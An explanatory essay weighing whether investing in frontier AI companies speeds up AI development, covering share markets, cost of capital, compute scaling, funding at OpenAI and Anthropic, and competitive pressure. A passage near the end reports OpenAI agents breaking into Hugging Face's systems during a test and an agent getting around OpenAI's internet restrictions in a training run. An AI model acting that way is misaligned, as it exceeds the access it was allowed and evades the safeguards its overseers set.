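# Does investing in AI companies speed up AI development? The causal arguments and what ethical investors have said

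## The question and the financial terms it needs

People who fear that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could do catastrophic harm disagree about whether to invest in the companies building it. Some have bought shares in frontier developers, which are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable general AI models, while others have turned down the chance. An alignment-motivated investor is anyone who makes that choice, either way, out of concern about harm from advanced AI ("alignment" is the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend). Much of the disagreement is about whether investing causes advanced AI to arrive sooner.

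Zvi Mowshowitz, a former trader who writes a long-running newsletter on AI, addressed the question "Should I invest in AI companies?" in *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* in March 2023. He answered, "Not if the company could plausibly be funding constrained," because investing in such companies "gives them more funding and more ambition, and thus accelerates AI". He made an exception for the biggest technology companies. These three claims need different evidence.

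One claim is that money speeds up AI development because a company with more of it can rent more computing power and hire more researchers, and so gets to its next model earlier. This only follows if a lack of money is what limits the company, which is why his short answer includes that condition. A company is funding-constrained if it would do more of its planned work with more money.

The claim about ambition is separate, and Mowshowitz does not explain how it works. He probably means that a company with plenty of money makes bigger plans. A start-up that can already pay for everything it plans to do is not funding-constrained, but another $50 million may lead its founders to plan more. This claim is harder to test because nobody can observe what the founders would have planned without the money.

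Mowshowitz made an exception for Google, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, but not Facebook. He wrote that the four had "essentially unlimited cash" and that their stock price made little or no difference to their funding. If that is right, investing in them would not meaningfully speed up work they had already planned. A soaring share price might still make their executives more ambitious, even if the companies already have all the cash they can use. He was also writing about their finances in early 2023, and a company can run short later if its spending plans grow fast enough.

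He applied the same reasoning to two related questions. Asked whether he had set up an AI exchange-traded fund (a basket of shares that investors can buy as a single share), he said no, because it did not seem net-positive. This seems slightly inconsistent with his exception for the giant companies, since such a fund might well consist largely of their shares. He also called both working directly to fund AI capabilities and building them "maximally bad", and said that which was worse depended on the scale of the work.

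Mowshowitz does not appear to have withdrawn the answer since, but he has made it more specific. Later in 2023 he joined the biotech investor Will Eden and others in a published conversation, *How to (hopefully ethically) make money off of AGI* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can). He said that investing was typically ethical, but that private stakes in companies like OpenAI or Anthropic raised ethical concerns because an investor could meaningfully change what the company pays to raise money. He considered shares in Microsoft and Google fine, along with shares in the chip designer Nvidia, which he thought was limited by how fast it could expand production. He disclosed that he owned shares in Microsoft and Google.

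By 2026 Mowshowitz was still holding his investments. In *Zvi's Mic Works!*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, he said he deliberately doesn't try hard to optimise them and leaves them all in place. When the host asked for advice about owning too many AI stocks, Mowshowitz talked about financial cushions and uncertainty, not the pace of AI. He still treats pace as a problem, though, and the need to slow frontier development is among the subjects of *Pick Your Poison*, another 2026 interview with him on the same podcast.

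### Who receives the money

"Investing in a company" can mean any of several transactions, and in some of them the company receives no money. In an invented example, the founders and staff of an AI company called Larkspur own all of its 8 million shares.

Larkspur needs chips, so it holds a private funding round. It creates 2 million new shares and sells them at $10 each to a venture capital fund, which invests in young companies. Larkspur receives $20 million, and the fund now owns a fifth of the company.

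Two years later Larkspur lists on a stock exchange (an "initial public offering", or IPO). It creates another 2.5 million shares and sells them to the public at $40 each, which brings in $100 million before fees. The venture fund also sells half a million of its own shares at the same price. The public pays $120 million in all, of which $20 million goes to the fund.

A month after the listing, Ana buys 100 shares through her broker at $45 each. The seller is Ben, who bought at the IPO. Ben gets the $4,500, and Larkspur gets nothing.

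In the primary market, a company sells new shares and receives the money. In the secondary market, investors trade existing shares and the company receives nothing. Larkspur's funding round was a primary sale, Ana's purchase was a secondary one, and the listing was a mixture. Listings often are, so if Anthropic lists its shares, it will matter how many of those on sale are new. Shares in private companies can also be sold on the secondary market. If a Larkspur engineer had sold some shares to the venture fund before the listing, the engineer, not Larkspur, would have received the money. So knowing that somebody has "bought into" a private AI company isn't enough to tell whether the company received any money.

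Dollars & Sense's *Leveraging Financial Markets for Social Justice* (2022) gives the example of the ride-hailing company Lyft, which raised $2.34 billion by selling 32.5 million shares at $72 each when it listed in March 2019. The magazine puts sales of this kind at under 0.2% of all US stock sales in a year. Companies also receive cash when they borrow from banks or issue bonds.

When Ana and Ben trade existing Larkspur shares, Larkspur receives no cash, but the price they trade at helps set the terms on which it can next raise money. Dollars & Sense therefore goes too far when it claims that trading existing shares does not affect the company in any way.

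### The cost of capital

The cost of capital is the expected return a company must offer investors to obtain their money. For a loan, this is roughly the interest rate. When a company sells new shares, a higher cost of capital means the existing owners must give up a larger share of the company to raise the same amount.

Investors in the private round might expect Larkspur, once it has their $20 million, to be worth $200 million in five years. If they require an expected return of 15% a year, the company is worth $200 million ÷ 1.15⁵ to them today, or about $100 million, and their $20 million buys a fifth of it. If they require 20% a year, the company is worth only about $80 million today and the same $20 million buys a quarter. Larkspur's prospects are the same in both cases, but in the second its founders give up a larger share of the company to buy the same chips, so they may decide to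 raise less. A project that they expect to earn 17% a year is also worth doing when capital costs 15% but not when it costs 20%.

A purchase on the secondary market could affect a company by adding to demand for its shares, which would raise the share price and lower the company's cost of capital. A participant in the conversation between Eden and Mowshowitz made this point, and added that a billionaire should take the effect into account but a 28-year-old tech worker could ignore it. Eden called the link very loose, though not zero, and asked what a high share price does for a company that has issued no new shares since its IPO. The reply was that most big technology companies issue new shares every year to pay their employees. This did not persuade Mowshowitz, who expected such companies to scale those awards to the share price anyway.

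### The difference one investor makes

An investment's marginal effect is the difference between what happens if the investor buys and what would happen if she didn't. This can be less than the amount the company receives. If Larkspur's venture fund had not invested and a second fund would have supplied $15 million of the $20 million, the first fund's marginal effect on Larkspur's bank balance was $5 million. The fraction that others would have supplied, here three quarters, is the replacement share. It can greatly reduce the effect of even a primary purchase, and Mowshowitz does not mention it in his 2023 answer.

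The marginal effect is much harder to see for listed shares, but a commenter in *Ethical AI investments?* tried to estimate it. The discussion began with someone who had sold shares in Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta because they did not want to invest in the end of humanity. The commenter first set an upper limit, reasoning that buying $1,000 of Microsoft shares cannot make Microsoft more than $1,000 richer, because if it did, Microsoft would buy its own shares until the advantage went away.

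To get below the ceiling, the commenter asked what Microsoft does with its share price. It can sell new shares, it can use shares to pay staff or buy other companies, and it can borrow, perhaps on better terms if lenders see a more valuable company. But Microsoft had for several years been buying back more shares than it issued, so on the first two counts a lower price would, if anything, save it money. The commenter set those at zero and worked out the borrowing:

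- Suppose a fall in the share price from $300 to $100 would raise Microsoft's interest rate from 2% to 4%. Then each cent off the price adds 0.0001 of a percentage point.
- On debts of about $60 billion, that comes to $60,000 a year.
- Suppose selling $300,000 of shares pushes the price down by one cent for one month. Then the sale costs Microsoft a twelfth of $60,000, or $5,000.
- Suppose a tenth of Microsoft's spending goes on AI. Then AI work loses $500.

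That is about a sixth of a cent for each dollar of shares sold. Nearly every input is a guess, and the commenter acknowledged that the error bars were larger than the number. One reply in *Ethical AI investments?* objected to the last step because Microsoft might well spend most of an *extra* dollar on AI even if it spends only a small part of its *average* dollar there. The objection is a good one, but if the whole $5,000 went to AI, the estimate would rise tenfold to a bit under two cents on the dollar, still far below what a primary purchase with no replacement could do.

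Other replies objected to treating a small effect as zero, since an action that is unlikely to matter can still matter on average if the rare effect is large enough. Another person compared the argument to excusing a vote for Hitler on the grounds that a single ballot will not swing the result. The comparison has some force against anyone who thinks only about their own trade, but adding up many trades does not change the effect per dollar sold. If ten thousand people each sell $300,000 of Microsoft shares, $3 billion in total, AI work loses $5 million on the commenter's assumptions.

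### Whether faster is worse

Nothing so far settles whether speeding up AI would be bad. Whether investment speeds up AI is a factual question, separate from the value judgment about whether faster is worse, which also depends on some further facts. A reader could consistently accept every link in Mowshowitz's causal chain and conclude that one should invest *more*. Mowshowitz himself noted that someone who dismissed the risks and only wanted profit would reach a different answer.

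The case for speed is serious. Advanced AI might bring large economic gains and much faster medical research, and people who are ill or old now will miss whatever arrives too late for them. People who favor speed therefore think delay would harm people, even if nobody can identify them. They may accept that AI carries some risk but think the chance of catastrophe is low, or doubt that delay would reduce it, since extra years only help if somebody uses them to make AI safer.

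A rough calculation shows where the two sides disagree. About 60 million people die each year out of a world population of a little over 8 billion, or roughly 0.7%. If advanced AI would prevent all of those deaths as soon as it arrived, which is a very generous assumption, and only people alive today count, then a one-year delay is worth having if it cuts the chance of AI killing everyone by more than about 0.7 percentage points. Someone should therefore want the delay if they think a year of extra safety research and rule-making would cut that chance by several points, but not if they think it would cut it by a tenth of a point. Giving weight to future generations makes the required reduction far smaller, because extinction would prevent them from ever living, while a year's wait would affect them very little.

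Most of the debate about investing is among people who assume that slower AI development is safer, so they argue about whether investing speeds it up, not whether speeding it up would be bad. They have still made different decisions. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, has invested in AI companies including DeepMind and Anthropic with the aim of spending the proceeds on AI safety. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, was also an early investor in Anthropic. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the grant-maker that Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna fund, has supported AI safety research and, in its early years, OpenAI. Wei Dai, a cryptographer whose "b-money" proposal anticipated Bitcoin, passed up a chance to invest in Anthropic and says he does not regret it. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, has tried to calculate how much a company's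 behavior changes when an investor sells its shares.

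## How added money could buy faster progress

Suppose an investor buys $10 million of new shares in Larkspur, the fictional AI company from the last section, and nobody else would have supplied the money. The investment speeds up AI development only if Larkspur spends the money, can buy what it needs, and gets useful research out of it.

### From a dollar to a better model

Larkspur would probably spend most of the money on compute, the computing power it uses to train its models and run them for customers. It would rent time on specialized chips in another company's data center. It would also hire researchers and engineers, and pay for data, such as licensed text or problems that experts write for a model to practice on.

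Researchers use some of the compute for experiments, most of them small, to find out which training methods work. They then use the best methods in a few much larger training runs. With more compute, Larkspur could try more ideas each month and train a bigger model or train one for longer. In 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues measured the effect of scale alone by training language models of many sizes. They found that the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word, was roughly proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05. Ten times the compute therefore cut the loss by about 11%, and 10% more compute cut it by about half a percent. A small drop in loss can go with a large gain in useful skills, but a slightly bigger budget still tends to produce only a slightly better model.

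Added money may not speed up progress, because a company can leave it in the bank, as Anthropic has mostly done so far. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz's review of the company's IPO prospectus, reports that by the end of June 2026 Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments.

Unspent money can still have an effect, because a company with more cash can survive a bigger mistake about its future growth and so can risk bigger orders for capacity. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said early in 2026 that the company would go bankrupt if he bought capacity for growth that came a year late, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*.

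Added money may also take a year or more to speed up research. Mint's *Anthropic has more cash than Nvidia and Apple combined* reports that Anthropic typically buys compute 12 to 18 months ahead, so compute ordered in December 2026 might not be used for an experiment until 2028. When the chips arrive, the company may use them to serve customers, which would help research only later, through the revenue. It may also have ordered too many chips. In The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, brokers described AI start-ups with spare servers in December 2026. Experiments can also fail, and a large training run can produce a model that is no better than the last one.

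### When a lack of money has held research back

Economists have tested whether a lack of funding limits research in other industries. In *Assessing the Contribution of Venture Capital to Innovation* (2000), Samuel Kortum and Josh Lerner studied patents in 20 US industries over about three decades. Industries with more venture capital produced more patents, but that doesn't show that the money caused them, since funds may invest where inventions are already on the way. So Kortum and Lerner used a policy change from 1979, when the US government clarified that pension funds could invest in venture capital. Far more money then went into venture funds, for a reason that had little to do with new inventions. They estimated that venture capital accounted for about 8% of industrial innovation from 1983 to 1992, although it averaged less than 3% of what companies spent on research and development.

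This is fairly good evidence that the kind of money Larkspur raises can lead to more inventions. But venture capitalists also pick promising companies and advise them, so some of the effect may not come from the money. And patent counts don't show how much sooner an invention arrived.

In *Financing Innovation and Growth* (2009), James Brown, Steven Fazzari and Bruce Petersen studied 1,347 listed US high-tech companies from 1990 to 2004, a period that included a boom in R&D and the fall that followed. They estimated how much each company's R&D spending changed with its cash flow and with the money it raised from new shares, after controlling for its earlier R&D spending. Both had large effects on young companies but little effect on mature ones. The effects on young companies were large enough to explain about three quarters of the national R&D boom.

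Part of the usual explanation is that research is hard to borrow against. Most R&D spending is wages, so if a project fails, the lender has nothing to repossess. But frontier developers also spend heavily on chips, which a lender can repossess. Hindustan Times describes deals in which a specially created company borrows money, buys chips and rents them to Anthropic, while the chip designer Broadcom backs much of the debt. One such deal raised $35 billion, and Broadcom announced another worth $63 billion in October 2026. A frontier developer that cannot sell new shares therefore has financing options that a software company in 1995 did not, and the 1990s results may overstate how much it would have to cut spending.

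OpenAI's early history bears more directly on the question. It began in 2015 as a non-profit funded by donations. In a 2024 post about its dispute with Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, OpenAI said it had realized in early 2017 that AGI would take vast amounts of compute, costing billions of dollars a year. It had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. In March 2019 it set up a company that could take investors' money, with a cap on their returns. That July, Microsoft invested $1 billion and became its cloud supplier. GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from early 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). GPT-3, which OpenAI trained on a Microsoft cluster and announced in 2020, had 175 billion.

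OpenAI published this account while Musk was suing it, and it had an interest in showing that it needed investors, but the sums support its account. Donations of around $135 million could not pay for billions of dollars of compute a year, so OpenAI was clearly limited by funding. A much larger model followed within about a year of Microsoft's investment.

### Who pays for compute in 2026

Frontier developers now spend far larger sums. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier. OpenAI plans to spend about $856 billion on compute and infrastructure between 2026 and 2030, plus $262 billion on everything else, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030*.

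The gap between a company's spending and its revenue is a rough measure of how much of that spending outside capital covers. Investors and lenders have to fill the gap with new money or money they supplied earlier. For Anthropic, the table uses the operating losses in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. For OpenAI, it uses "cash burn", the cash a company uses up beyond what it brings in. The 2026 figure comes from The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026), and the revenue forecasts come from Dina (2026), in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*. The two measures differ slightly, so small differences between the companies are not meaningful.

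| Company and period | Revenue | Spending | Gap | Gap as a share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | $0.39 billion | $3.4 billion | $2.98 billion | 89% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.59 billion | $12.7 billion | $8.06 billion | 64% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $16.29 billion | $17.0 billion | $0.69 billion | 4% |
| OpenAI, 2026 (forecast) | $35 billion | $80 billion | $45 billion | 56% |
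| OpenAI, 2027 (forecast) | $105 billion | $145 billion | $40 billion | 28% |
| OpenAI, 2026–2030 (plan from July 2026) | $840 billion | $1,118 billion | $278 billion | 25% |

The last row is probably too low, since OpenAI's cash burn for 2026 is running about 80% above its earlier forecast.

These shares are for all spending. Nobody can say which dollars paid for compute, but it is possible to set limits on how much of it outside capital funded. In the first half of 2025 Anthropic's compute bill was 201% of its revenue, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), so outside capital must have paid for at least half of it. A year later the bill was 55% of revenue, so customers could have covered all of it. Under OpenAI's five-year plan, outside capital would pay for between 2% and 32% of compute, depending on whether revenue goes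 first to compute or to other expenses.

The table understates the role of outside capital because others buy many of the chips. When a cloud company or a group of lenders pays for a data center and Anthropic rents it over ten years, Anthropic's accounts show the rent but not the investors' upfront money, which is recorded elsewhere.

OpenAI is plausibly funding-constrained now. Dina reported in December that it was still trying to close a $20 billion funding round, had given investors more time, and had no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes borrowing expensive. It raised $122 billion in March but was on course to use that up by 2028, according to CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports* (2026), which predates the higher forecast for this year. Mowshowitz's advice against investing in companies that might be short of money seems to apply to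 OpenAI.

Anthropic looks different, at least for the next year, because it had enough money to make its contracted payments without earning anything. Institutional backers invested more than $90 billion in the first five months of 2026, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). At the end of September, before its shares were listed, Anthropic held about $132 billion, and its contracts required payments of $70.7 billion over the following 12 months, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic Founders Pocket $2B*.

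But those contracts total $900.9 billion, with about half due before the end of 2030. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, points out that Anthropic's annual revenue would have to reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup this kind of spending. If growth slows before then, Anthropic could suddenly run short of funding.

### How many days sooner

A simple illustration gives a sense of how much time added money might buy. It is not an estimate for any real company.

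Suppose the compute in a company's largest training runs grows by a factor of g each year, and that extra money raises its budget by a fraction f at every date. At time t, in years, the company can now afford (1 + f) × C × gᵗ instead of C × gᵗ, where C is what it could afford at the start. The time it gains is the time that ordinary growth would have taken to multiply the budget by 1 + f. If that time is T, then gᵀ = 1 + f, and so

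T = ln(1 + f) ÷ ln(g) years,

where ln is the natural logarithm. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated in 2024 that training compute was growing four to five times a year. With g = 5:

- a budget 1% larger reaches a given scale about 2.3 days sooner;
- a budget 10% larger reaches it about 22 days sooner;
- a budget twice as large reaches it about 157 days sooner.

The gains are small because the company would soon have reached the same scale anyway. If growth slowed to a doubling each year, the 10% increase would save about 50 days. Added money therefore saves more time when growth is slower.

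Adding even 1% to an AI company's compute spending is expensive to sustain. Anthropic spent on compute at a rate of about $18 billion a year in the first half of 2026, and 1% of that is $180 million. If spending grew fivefold each year, an investor would have to add $900 million the next year and $4.5 billion the year after. A single payment of $180 million might make the training runs it helped pay for happen a couple of days sooner. It would do little to speed up later runs unless the early progress attracted more customers or investors.

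The formula also depends on several assumptions:

- The company spends the added money on training in the same proportion as the rest of its budget.
- It can use the compute as soon as it pays for it. A fixed delay would make the gain arrive later, but would leave it the same size.
- A given scale always produces the same capability. In practice training methods improve too. If they made each unit of compute three times as useful every year, whatever the budget, a given capability would arrive about 13 days sooner with 10% more money, not 22.
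- The company is in the lead. If it is a year behind, then reaching a given scale 22 days sooner does not change when somebody first gets there.
- Compute costs the same however much the company buys.

### When buyers compete for the same chips

The price of compute rose in 2026. Customers who renewed long rentals of Hopper chips, an older Nvidia design, agreed to pay up to twice their original rate, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips* (2026). Rents for the newer B300 rose by more than 60% after its release. When prices rise like this, some of the added money buys no extra compute.

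In the extreme case, the supply of chips is fixed. Suppose Larkspur has grown to account for a fifth of all spending on AI chips, and an investment raises its budget by 10% while every other buyer's budget stays the same. Total spending rises by 2%, and with supply fixed, so does the price of chips. Larkspur gets 7.8% more compute (1.10 ÷ 1.02), and everyone else gets 2% less. By the formula, Larkspur is about 17 days ahead of its old schedule and its rivals are four or five days behind theirs.

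The total amount of compute has not changed, so the effect on AI as a whole depends on who gained the chips and who lost them. If Larkspur is the leading developer, frontier AI advances faster. If Larkspur is well behind and the chips would otherwise have gone to the leader, the investment slightly delays the leader. If the chips came from a company that was using them to recommend videos, more compute now goes into frontier research.

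Chip supply does not stay fixed for long, however. Nvidia's data center revenue was $107.6 billion in the quarter to 25 October, 110% more than a year earlier, Observer reported. High prices also encourage chip makers to build more factories, so investment that only diverts chips from a rival this year may increase the total supply a few years from now.

By late November the shortage seemed to be easing. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus. A summary of its reporting by the news site NOWnews (2026) gives some figures:

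- An executive at one company that runs AI models for others said that multi-year rents for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had fallen by 30–40% in a few weeks.
- The hourly rent for Nvidia's B200 fell by 8.8% between 8 and 24 November.
- At one event for trading chip rentals, 59% of those present wanted to sell and 23% wanted to buy.

It is too early to know whether this will last. Most compute is sold under private long-term contracts, so public prices cover only a small part of the market. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, still says the world has built far too little compute.

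If servers are idle, a company can buy their capacity without taking any from a rival. An added dollar could therefore increase total compute in use more in December 2026 than it would have in the summer. But a company that is trying to get rid of servers doesn't need an investor's help to rent more.

Compute can also move between buyers without anyone investing. Michael Parekh, in *SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (2026), noted that Anthropic was returning chips. He also suggested that new curbs on Chinese companies' remote use of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia might free capacity for OpenAI and Anthropic.

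### What money does not quickly buy

Some of what AI companies buy takes years to arrive, however much they pay. Anthropic expects to spend $125–150 billion on additional computing capacity, using Google-designed AI chips, for delivery between 2028 and 2031. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) reports that the company, despite its large cash holdings, told investors that failing to secure enough computing power was a major risk. The chips need high-bandwidth memory, nearly all of which comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. New chip and memory factories take years to build.

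Getting electricity can take even longer. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that the typical US power project completed in 2023 had taken nearly five years from requesting a grid connection to starting operation. A data center can install its own generators, but it has to wait for those too if enough other companies are ordering them.

Skilled staff are also scarce. A company can hire a researcher quickly by taking one from a rival, but this doesn't increase the total number of researchers. The economist Austan Goolsbee found in 1998 that much of the US government's R&D spending went into higher pay for scientists and engineers, because their numbers could not grow quickly. He concluded that the usual estimates of how much research the spending produced might be 30–50% too high. Some of the added money for AI research probably goes into higher pay too.

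This limit may matter less as AI systems do more of the research, because a company could then rent compute instead of hiring people. Anthropic already uses its models for research. It warned investors that this might make capabilities advance faster than safety measures, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*.

Frontier developers also held back some training for safety reasons in 2026, even though they had the money to continue. During a test in July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. In its September post *Path to Astra*, OpenAI said it had also kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on hold until 28 August. On 20 September, an agent in another training run got around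 OpenAI's internet restrictions, and the Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI was pausing other training and testing in which its most capable models could use tools. Anthropic said in August that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. The Indian Express reported that, according to Anthropic's prospectus, the company had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns.

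Under the formula's assumptions, a two-week halt to all of a company's progress would cancel the gain from a budget increase of about 6%. OpenAI's two-week pause covered only part of its training, and its researchers could presumably do other work, so the company probably lost less than two weeks of progress. An investor's money might even shorten such a pause if the company spent it on the security work that was holding up training.

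## How funding changes a firm's plans and its rivals' plans

Mowshowitz's claim that investment gives AI companies "more ambition" is about their plans, not their budgets. A company's plans can change when the price investors pay for its shares changes, even if it raises the same amount of cash.

Larkspur sold a fifth of the company for $20 million to investors who expected its value to double to $200 million in five years. Keener investors might have paid the same amount for only 2%. Larkspur would have bought the same chips, but those investors would have valued it at $1 billion and would need it to be worth $2 billion to earn the same return. If the stock market then values companies like Larkspur at ten times their annual revenue, its founders would need annual revenue of $20 million in the first case and $200 million in the second.

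Larkspur doesn't owe anyone that return, but if it falls short, it will probably have to sell its next shares on worse terms. Employees who took part of their pay in shares will also be disappointed and may leave. Founders who want to avoid this have a reason to choose the plan that grows the company fastest, which for an AI company may mean training bigger models and releasing them sooner.

A high valuation can also make it easier for founders to ignore impatient shareholders, because selling 2% of a company leaves them with more control than selling 20%. It is also hard to tell whether a high valuation causes a firm's ambition or the reverse. According to TechCrunch, Anthropic told potential investors in spring 2023 that it planned to build a model ten times more capable than the best then available, and that this would take a billion dollars over 18 months. Anthropic had this ambition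 before it raised the money, but investors made the plan affordable and perhaps harder to abandon.

### Pressure to earn and to release

Investors may also expect a product, or a certain revenue by a certain date. Anthropic's early history is a partial test of whether such expectations force companies to release products early. The company trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in spring 2022 and kept it for safety research. Jaan Tallinn, who had led Anthropic's first funding round, said in Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* that Anthropic could have released Claude much earlier but waited because of safety concerns. Taking investors' money therefore did not force an early release, although these investors were unusually patient. Anthropic said in March 2023 that it had begun releasing Claude because the gap between Claude and what the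 public could already use had narrowed, which suggests that it was responding to rivals' products rather than shareholders' demands.

Companies also hurry when they don't need investors' money. Microsoft had plenty of cash when it released its chatbot, but Ethics Unwrapped, a business-ethics project at the University of Texas, notes that the company described the pace of the release as "frantic".

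The sums are much larger now. In January 2026 Dario Amodei wrote that the trillions of dollars at stake in AI were a "trap", as Quartz reported. By September his company, Anthropic, was reportedly hoping for a valuation of about $2 trillion in its stock market listing. Yet Hindustan Times argued that slower progress at the frontier would barely affect Anthropic's revenue, because its models were already more than intelligent enough for most business customers. This is plausible if every company slows down. But if only Anthropic did, customers could switch to a rival's newer model, and a $2 trillion valuation would give Anthropic a strong reason not to slow down.

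### A well-known backer

A prominent investor can bring an AI company more than her own money. Other investors may take her decision as a sign that the company is sound, and if she is known for worrying about AI, researchers with the same worries may feel better about working there.

Anthropic's reputation for safety seems to help it hire. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that many of its recruits joined because of some responsible practice it was known for. Tallinn's name probably added to that reputation in 2021, but nobody has measured by how much, and the founders' work on GPT-3 would have attracted people anyway.

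The effect of hiring on the pace of AI depends on where the recruits came from. Someone who would otherwise have stayed at a university or a non-profit adds to the number of people building frontier models if their work makes Claude more capable, whereas a researcher hired from OpenAI does not.

### "This is proliferation"

Tallinn himself saw a danger in creating another competitor. In the Semafor interview, he said of his investment that "it's great to have this safety-focused thing" but also that "this is proliferation". The word usually refers to the spread of nuclear weapons, where one more country with a bomb can make the world more dangerous even if that country is careful. A company with no close rival loses little by testing a model for an extra six months, but if a rival might release a similar model in that time, the company could lose customers by waiting.

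Remmelt Ellen, an organizer of the research program AI Safety Camp, made a much harsher version of the argument in 2025. Several of Anthropic's founders had led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI, which Ellen thinks greatly accelerated the field. They then left to start Anthropic, promising to put safety first. Safety-minded investors supplied its early money, and respected figures advised engineers to apply for jobs there. Anthropic later raised far more from investors with no special interest in safety, including $8 billion from Amazon, and competed with OpenAI on capabilities.

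Ellen sees the same pattern in the earlier histories of DeepMind and OpenAI. In each case, people who were worried about AI trusted the founders and helped them get started, then lost influence as the company came to depend on a technology giant. He grants that Anthropic has been less reckless than OpenAI but still considers it reckless.

Ellen acknowledges that his analysis is not balanced. Much of the harm he describes happened before Anthropic existed. Its backers can't have caused GPT-3, for example. It is also unclear what the founders would have done without funding. If they had stayed at OpenAI, it would have had one fewer competitor but would have kept some of the people who were best at building large models.

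He is more persuasive about how rivals react. He draws on a book by the journalist Karen Hao, who reports that GPT-3 led DeepMind to put more resources into language models in 2020. Google's leaders turned down a proposal to pool the company's computing power for one giant model. They changed their minds only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, then declared a "code red" and merged their two AI labs. Meta and the big Chinese technology companies also committed only after ChatGPT's release.

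Ellen guesses that a product like ChatGPT arrived at least a few years earlier because OpenAI existed. That may well be too high, but even a tenth of it would be several months, compared with the 22 days gained from a 10% larger budget at recent rates of growth. A new competitor could therefore matter far more than the computing power it adds.

But Google hurried in response to a product, which came seven years after OpenAI's founding. Judged by its products, Anthropic probably did little to speed up its rivals at first. Ellen lists features that it released before OpenAI did, such as an agent that could operate a computer, and concedes that none was a major advance. Anthropic's effect on its rivals is probably larger now that it is at or near the front. Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* quotes Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September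 2026, as writing that it and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence".

### The founding of OpenAI

OpenAI began partly as a reaction to Google, which had bought DeepMind in 2014. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote in an email to Elon Musk that if AI was going to be developed anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They and others announced OpenAI that December. The email later came out in a legal dispute between Musk and Altman.

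Tallinn was an early investor in DeepMind and sat on its board, so one can trace a path from his money to DeepMind, Google's purchase of it, OpenAI, and finally the people who left OpenAI to start Anthropic. But Google already had a strong AI lab of its own, and neural networks had been improving quickly since 2012, so somebody might well have started a rival without the DeepMind sale. It would therefore be a mistake to blame DeepMind's investors for everything that followed.

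Altman's email was about who would control AI, not how much Google was spending. OpenAI started as a non-profit, so nobody involved needed a high valuation or a quick return. Distrust of an existing company can lead founders to start a competitor, even with only donations to fund it. Investment became decisive later, when OpenAI needed Microsoft's money to train the models that its rivals then hurried to match.

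### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Competition can also change the plans of a company that meant to be careful. In September 2023 Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stricter safeguards for more capable models. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. Anthropic dropped that commitment in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February.

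Anthropic said it made the change because of its competitors. In the new policy, it argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

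People disagree about how big a change this was. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an insider's personal defense of the new version, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. A commenter on it cited an earlier description of such commitments, under which a company would delay its work "if needed". The commenter accepted that this did not explicitly promise a unilateral pause, but thought it would be strange to read it as "unless other groups are not also delaying".

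Anthropic didn't mention pressure from its own investors in its explanation. Their expectations may have played some part, since it was raising tens of billions of dollars in the same months and falling behind would have hurt its valuation, but there is no direct evidence that they did. Funding is relevant to the stated reason mainly because rivals needed money to advance quickly. Governments could have removed much of the problem by requiring companies to pause, but they had not done so. Anthropic did pause some of its riskier training that August, so it remained willing to stop some work without a binding promise.

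### What a careful competitor might do for safety

Anthropic's defenders reply that a careful company at the frontier can change how its rivals behave. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". Anthropic publishes safety techniques that others can adopt, and its warnings about risk help governments and the public oversee the industry. Amodei also asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. He says that almost every time a few recruits have done so, those companies have become much more interested in the practice.

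The best recent evidence for the reply followed an essay that he published on 12 September 2026. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower improvement in AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up. He proposed three steps:

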